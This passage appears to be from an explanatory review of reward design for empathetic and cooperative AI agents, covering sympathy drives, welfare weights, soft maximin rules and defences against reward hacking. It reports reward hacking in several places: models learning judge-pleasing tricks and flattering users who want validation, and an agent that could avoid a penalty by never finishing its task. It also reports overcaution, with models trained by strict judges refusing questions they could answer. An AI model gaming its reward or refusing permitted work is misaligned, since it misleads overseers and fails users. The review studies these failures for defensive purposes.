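Byrnes proposes human social drives as a starting point, since people sometimes care about others they can't see. *Social drives 1* describes a "Sympathy Reward" that makes it pleasant to think a friend is happy and unpleasant to think the friend is suffering. The brain can produce this reward from a thought alone, so hearing that a friend abroad is ill still hurts. Most artificial agents get no reward or penalty just for thinking something. To copy the human drive, developers would need a reward that responds to the agent's beliefs about a person's condition, including beliefs about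 harm that no outside judge has noticed. Byrnes presents his account of the brain circuit behind sympathy as a hypothesis.

Byrnes doubts that concern for others follows automatically from the ability to imagine their experiences. Beren Millidge has argued that it does, because a brain represents its own happiness and someone else's in similar ways, so the value of one spills over to the other. In *Against empathy-by-default*, Byrnes replies that nobody likes feta just because they like tofu and the two look alike. A child who likes tofu might expect to like feta, but the first bite would show whether they do. Likewise, a friend's dinner never fills your own stomach, so learning would soon remove any pleasure that had spilled over from your own dinners. Some further mechanism has to keep the concern in place. The robot had such a mechanism, because its objective still included the cat's estimated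 welfare after the robot had learned that harm to the cat did not harm the robot.

Byrnes also describes how human sympathy goes wrong. Another person's suffering is unpleasant to think about, and people can relieve that feeling by helping, but also by looking away or by deciding that the sufferer is an enemy or not really a person. *Be Considerate* reports a related problem in artificial agents. Most of its reward functions count the effect on others only once the agent finishes its task, so in some settings the agent could avoid the penalty by never finishing.

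People can also feel sympathy for things that don't need it, such as teddy bears. Sympathy can make people care more about how others feel than about what others want, as when someone is tempted to slip an antidepressant into an unhappy friend's drink. It also makes people easy to manipulate by acting sad. Byrnes thinks the desire for approval usually holds back the urge to override other people's wishes, so an AI with sympathy alone might lack an important restraint.

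Byrnes writes that "No one knows" which reward function would make a powerful agent care about people, and he allows that there may be none. He is mainly concerned with future agents that learn chiefly by reinforcement, which he considers much harder to align than today's language models.

### How much concern, and for whom?

How high λ needs to be depends on how much reward the agent gives up by helping and how much others gain. In one experiment in *Be Considerate*, two simulated agents each had to make a box in a factory with only one key. The first agent gave its own reward a weight of 1, and the researchers varied the weight it gave to the second agent's reward.

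| Weight on the second agent | First agent's total reward | Second agent's total reward | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.011 | −24 | −123 | −147 |
| Between 0.011 and 1 | −25 | −33 | −58 |
| Above 1 | −33 | −25 | −58 |

The first agent loses 1 point by returning the key and saves the second agent 90, so any weight above 1/90 on the second agent's reward is enough to make the first return it. With a weight above 1 (equivalent to a λ above 0.5), the first agent also lets the second use the key first, which moves 8 points from the first to the second and leaves the sum unchanged. A λ of 0.1 is more than enough for the key to be returned, but it would produce no cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. Developers who don't know which situations an agent will meet can't know in advance which λ would suit them all.

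Choosing λ is harder when more people are involved. Albarracin and colleagues suggest dividing it equally among everyone else. In a group of eleven, an agent with a λ of 0.5 would then give each of the ten others a weight of 0.05, a tenth of the weight it gives itself. If it played the prisoner's dilemma with one of them and the result affected nobody else, it would defect. Its λ would have to be above 0.87 for cooperation to be the better choice whatever its partner did.

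Dividing concern equally is only one option. Bussmann and colleagues mention averaging the welfare of all the others, which is a utilitarian rule, or counting only whoever is worst off, which focuses on suffering. Developers also have to decide whose welfare to include. They could even give some people a negative weight, but *Be Considerate* warns that the agent would then try to make those people worse off.

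Its garden example shows that concern for one party can harm another. Three agents are heading for an exit, and the shortest path crosses the second agent's garden. The second agent loses 20 if anyone walks through it. If the first agent gives the second no weight, it crosses the garden. With a weight of 1, it goes around. With a weight of 10, it gives up 50 to build a fence that keeps everyone out. The third agent then has to take the longer path as well, even though the first agent still cares about it as much as about itself.

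## How can a system be protected against a poor measure of a value?

A reward that scores a reply or estimates someone's welfare depends on a measure that may be wrong. If the reward covers several objectives, training has less to gain from pushing any one score to an extreme. Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2021), in *Improving performance in multi-objective decision-making in Bottles environments with soft maximin approaches*, argue that this reduces the effect of Goodhart's law if the rule for combining the scores stops any one objective from dominating and the measures are fairly uncorrelated. They offer this as a reason for their approach but don't test it directly.

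### Errors that several measures share

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) splits a judge's score into three parts:

score = true quality + bias + noise

A score is biased when features such as length or flattery raise it without improving the reply. Reward hacking occurs when training increases the average bias instead of the quality of the replies.

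Using several measures protects against a flaw in one of them but not against a flaw they all share. Suppose the developers score the support assistant on understanding, concern, relevance, clarity and the user's mood, and use the lowest of the five scores as the reward. A trick that adds 0.10 to the clarity score alone doesn't raise the reward unless clarity is the lowest score. A warm tone that adds 0.10 to all five scores raises the reward by 0.10. If the developers used the average instead, the trick would add 0.02 to the reward and the tone would still add 0.10.

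Empathy measures probably share flaws. In the study by Kumar and colleagues, experts' ratings of perceived empathy mostly reflected one overall impression. Accuracy is a better check on an empathy measure than a second empathy measure, because sympathetic phrases don't change whether a claim matches the medical guidance.

Rewarding the lowest score also means that training optimizes only that score. Version C scores 0.90 on accuracy and 0.35 on empathy, so training would raise its empathy score, which the developers have the least reason to trust.

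### Soft maximin in small worlds

Maximin maximises the lowest score. Smith and colleagues wanted a softer rule that gives low scores more weight without ignoring the rest. Their main proposal, SFELLA, applies a logarithm to gains and an exponential penalty to losses, then adds the results. A gain of 3 counts as 1.39, and a loss of 3 counts as −19.1.

They compared SFELLA with a plain sum and with an earlier method that secures a set level of safety before pursuing the main goal. The agents lived in four small grid worlds and received one score for finishing a task and another for not disturbing their surroundings. In two worlds, they delivered bottles that they sometimes dropped, and the bottles broke in only one of these. In the others, they had to move a box without trapping it in a corner (Sokoban) or close doors behind them. The researchers judged the agents by a further score, hidden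 from them, that included penalties for damage such as a broken bottle. These are the averages over 5,000 rounds of learning, repeated 100 times:

| World | SFELLA | Safety threshold first | Plain sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakable bottles | 6.54 | 1.81 | 1.48 |
| Unbreakable bottles | 27.99 | 27.09 | 28.76 |
| Doors | 4.38 | 3.87 | −0.47 |
| Sokoban | −10.29 | 10.76 | −14.97 |

SFELLA did much better than the threshold method with breakable bottles and much worse in Sokoban. Once learning had finished, the best of the new rules and the threshold method performed about equally well. The results also depended heavily on how the scores were scaled. Multiplying the safety score by 100 cut SFELLA's result with breakable bottles to −3.49, while dividing the main score by 100 raised its Sokoban result to 10.86. SFELLA's advantage with breakable bottles disappeared when the researchers applied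 the rule to each reward instead of to the agent's estimates of long-run reward.

These experiments show that a soft rule can speed up learning in some tasks. They provide little evidence about Goodhart's law, because the agents had no way to raise a score by exploiting flaws in the measure.

SFELLA's logarithm also keeps rewarding further gains. Raising a score from 3 to 6 adds 0.56, whereas a related rule that is exponential throughout adds only 0.05. Rewarding large gains makes sense when an agent collects something it can count exactly. For an empathy score, a rule that adds almost nothing for further gains at high scores is safer, because very high scores are the most likely to contain large errors.

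### A floor on the doubtful score

A floor can remove the reward for extra sympathy altogether, but only if the developers set it on empathy. If they set a floor on accuracy and maximise empathy, training pushes the empathy score, which is the less reliable of the two, as high as it can. They could instead require an average empathy score of 0.55 and maximise accuracy, so that extra sympathy adds no reward once the assistant meets the floor. A and B both meet it, and B ranks higher because its accuracy is 0.60 and A's is 0.40.

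The assistant may still meet the floor by using stock phrases. If these add 0.15 to the score, an assistant whose replies deserve 0.40 will score 0.55 and pass. The floor limits how far training exploits the measure, but it doesn't make the measure more accurate.

*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes a method for choosing the level that Moskovitz and colleagues published in 2023. The researchers train models to maximise a reward with no penalty for drifting from the starting model, and compare the scores with those of a more trusted "gold" model. This locates the point beyond which a higher reward no longer means a better reply. They repeat the process, keep the most cautious estimate, and use Lagrange multipliers to train the final model up to that target.

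Developers of an empathy reward would need their own trusted score to find this point, most likely human ratings. Yao and colleagues' empathy reward already has a pass mark, but their human evaluation compared whole models, so it can't show how much the pass mark helped.

### Subtracting a margin for error

Developers can also reduce a score when they are unsure of it. Suppose one reply has an estimated empathy of 0.80, give or take 0.30, and another has 0.70, give or take 0.05. The first has the higher estimate, but subtracting each reply's margin of error leaves the first with 0.50 and the second with 0.65.

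The margin usually comes from an ensemble, a group of reward models or judges that score the same reply. Developers can average the scores, take the lowest, or lower the average when the judges disagree. *UMM-RM* (2025) lists versions of all three among existing defences. Much of the early evidence comes from an artificial set-up in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, where a large "gold" model replaced the human raters. Smaller reward models learned from its labels, so researchers could see when training against these models began to lower the gold model's score. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) found that ensembles reduce this problem.

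How much they help depends on whether the judges make the same mistakes. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, consider J judges whose errors have the same variance, σ², and an average correlation of ρ. The error variance of their average score is

σ² × (1/J + ρ × (J − 1)/J)

Averaging the scores of five judges with uncorrelated errors cuts the error variance to a fifth. If the correlation is 0.5, the variance falls only to 0.6 of the original, and adding more judges can't bring it below half. In one of Afrin and Shihab's tests, a panel of four was equivalent to about 1.5 independent judges. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlap more between accurate models and between models from the same developer, so replacing weak judges with better ones may make the panel's mistakes more alike.

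Searching for a high score magnifies whatever error is left. If developers pick the highest-scoring of K replies, the average amount by which the panel overrates the winner is at most

√(2v × ln K)

where v is the error variance of the panel's average. The formula ignores errors that are the same for every reply to a prompt, and it assumes that large errors are about as rare as under a bell curve, or rarer. With 32 replies and a typical error of 0.10 per judge, the limit is 0.26 for one judge, 0.20 for five judges with a correlation of 0.5, and 0.12 for five with uncorrelated errors.

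Disagreement among judges can't reveal an error that they all make. Suppose five judges all give version A's comforting reply 0.80. The reply may deserve 0.80, or it may deserve 0.50 and all five may have overrated it. Because the judges agree in both cases, there is no margin to subtract. Afrin and Shihab prove that the judges' scores alone can't distinguish the two cases without further assumptions, so developers need outside evidence.

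A margin for disagreement could favour the wrong replies. The experts in the study by Kumar and colleagues agreed much more about practical advice than about understanding, so penalising disagreement would tend to favour advice over understanding.

Recent experiments have had mixed results. Afrin and Shihab had a small model write 32 answers to each of 120 mathematics problems and used five judges to pick one answer per problem. Ranking the answers by their average score gave a correct answer for 12 problems. Using the lowest score or penalising disagreement gave 13, but the model solved so few problems that this difference is not meaningful. The judge that had looked best beforehand, used alone, picked a correct answer for 9. On average, the panel of five beat single judges by 2.8 percentage points and overrated its choices much less.

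*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a model with an ensemble of four evaluator models, using their average verdict as the reward. The reward rose more smoothly than with one evaluator, but the trained model still learned tricks that worked on several evaluators.

Strict judges can cause a different kind of damage by teaching a model to refuse questions it could answer correctly. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained two language models to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". A correct answer earned 1 if the judge accepted it, a rejected answer earned 0, and "I don't know" earned 0.5. One strict judge wrongly rejected 11 of the 12 correct training answers about capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia. A Llama model trained with that judge then refused 98% of the new questions of this kind that it had previously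 answered correctly. With a majority vote of five equally strict judges, the two models still refused 85% and 95% of such questions, because the judges tended to reject the same correct answers.

*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) replaces the ensemble with an assumption about how closely the proxy correlates with the true reward, then trains for the worst true reward consistent with that assumption. Developers have to choose the correlation, and the researchers tried values from 0.1 to 0.9. For empathy, developers might use the correlation of about 0.40 that Huang, Liu and colleagues found between their judges and human raters. But that figure comes from ordinary conversations, and the correlation could be lower for the unusual replies that training produces.

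None of these tests of ensembles and pessimistic scores used an empathy reward. Pessimistic scoring helped against jailbreaks in a study by Siththaranjan and colleagues, but the raters in that study had followed conflicting instructions, so the problem showed up as disagreement. If raters all shared a liking for warm phrases, that bias would not show up as disagreement.

### Judges kept out of training

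A judge that took no part in training can supply some of the missing outside evidence. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer medical and scientific questions, with a language model judging each answer against a rubric. A panel of three stronger models from different companies then applied the same rubrics. At regular intervals, the researchers took the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met and counted how many all three panel models rejected.

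| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weaker) | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (stronger) | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

With the weaker judge, most of the apparent progress late in training was false. The judge often gave credit when an answer met only half of a criterion, implied something without stating it, or only touched on the right topic. The model trained with this judge peaked at step 200 on HealthBench, a separate medical test, and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The model trained with the stronger judge kept improving.

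Using a stronger judge in training did not fix the rubrics. Judges who used the rubric still preferred the trained model, while judges without it preferred the original. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. The same could happen with an empathy rubric that gives credit for naming the user's feelings, since a model could satisfy it by adding one sentence. Held-out judges therefore need to assess some replies without the rubric.

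The panel is expensive because it needs three calls to leading models for every criterion. Mahmoud and colleagues also tested a cheaper warning sign. They had the model write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then compared the probabilities it gave those answers with and without the rubric. The gap shrinks as the model learns the rubric's criteria during training. In all four main runs, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the panel's highest score, whereas the training judge's score peaked at or near the end of the run. Developers can use the gap to decide when to stop training, but not to judge whether the rubric was any good.

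Held-out judges may also be too lenient or too strict. To handle this, *Rubric Dropout* (2026) scores replies with both the training judge and a stronger one every 20 steps and tracks whether the gap between their scores widens. A judge that always scores 0.10 too high doesn't affect whether the gap widens.

Rescoring a model with other judges is one of the few safeguards that researchers have tried on empathy rewards. When Huang, Han and colleagues did this with their CARE model, it still beat the untrained model, but the margin was much smaller with GPT-5.5 as the judge.

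### Experts, split tests and the mix of users

Developers still have to check held-out judges against people. In medicine and science, Mahmoud and colleagues' panel agreed with human graders about as well as human graders usually agree with each other. Afrin and Shihab's results give a reason for caution about empathy, because they suggest that a single held-out judge would be unreliable on open-ended prompts. Two held-out judges from different families ranked mathematics answers somewhat alike, with a correlation of 0.42, but their correlation on open-ended prompts was −0.21.

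A small set of expert ratings is a better check on expressed empathy than a large set of crowdworker ratings, but developers who care about perceived empathy should also ask recipients. Kumar and colleagues' comparison of raters supports both points but doesn't show whether a model trained on expert ratings would behave better. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* adds that even correct human labels can miss what people intend, for instance when raters choose replies that only appear to match that intent.

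An average score can also hide serious damage. Yue and Vance compared the models trained by strict judges with models whose training included random rejections. For every 100 new questions, each group refused about 26 they had known how to answer, but the first group refused far more questions about capitals of former states. Only a separate test of that category revealed the difference.

For empathy, the most important split is between users who deserve agreement and users who don't. Zhang and colleagues found that standard tests missed the rise in endorsements, and they recommend pairing this split with an explicit request for honesty. Such a test detects the problem but doesn't correct it.

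They also tried to correct it by penalising endorsements during training, but the results were unreliable. A penalty for endorsing users who wanted to reflect on their situation lowered endorsement in one run and raised it in another. A second penalty depended on whether the user was at fault. Its first version made training collapse. A revised version removed the unwanted endorsements in one run, reduced them in another and failed in a third.

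Changing the users worked better, since the Qwen models trained without validation-seekers were no more likely to endorse at-fault posters than before. This is the strongest causal evidence for any safeguard on an empathy reward, though it comes from one small model and simulated users, and a Llama run did not fully match it. Removing those users also means that people who have done nothing wrong get less reassurance. Zhang and colleagues suggest adding users who reward being challenged, but they haven't tested this.

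They also argue that developers should report the mix of simulated users as they would report a reward function. This doesn't change the model, but it helps others decide what to test for. If a buyer learned that a quarter of the simulated users wanted to hear they were blameless, they would know to check how the assistant treats people who are in the wrong.

### Handing hard cases to a person

If no measure settles a trade-off, the system can ask a person. With many objectives, every possible action may count as a loss on at least one of them, and a cautious rule then favors doing nothing. SFELLA's developers later proposed that the agent ask a human mentor in this situation if a plain sum of the objectives would have favored acting and no other usable plan exists.

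When the choice depends on what the user wants, as with the eulogy, the user can answer. The frightened user can't judge whether her belief about the medicine is safe, so her case would need a professional. Suppose a service has a million conversations a day and refers 1% of them to professionals, who spend five minutes on each. That is 833 hours of work a day, which would take more than 100 people on eight-hour shifts. Users would have to wait, possibly in distress, and let a stranger read what they had written. The professionals would also disagree, as the experts did in the study by Kumar and colleagues.

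Referral also depends on the system detecting that a case is hard. If every judge rates version A's comforting reply highly, their scores won't conflict and nobody will see the conversation. People could therefore be least likely to see the most dangerous errors.

Rewarding the assistant for asking more often might catch some of them, but it could also teach it to give up on cases it can handle. Yue and Vance's models learned to respond "I don't know" to whole categories of questions, although they could still answer most of them correctly. When the researchers blocked those words, the Llama model answered 94% of the refused questions about former capitals correctly. An assistant trained by overly strict judges might likewise refer every question about stopping a medicine and leave the frightened user waiting for a warning it could have given her immediately.
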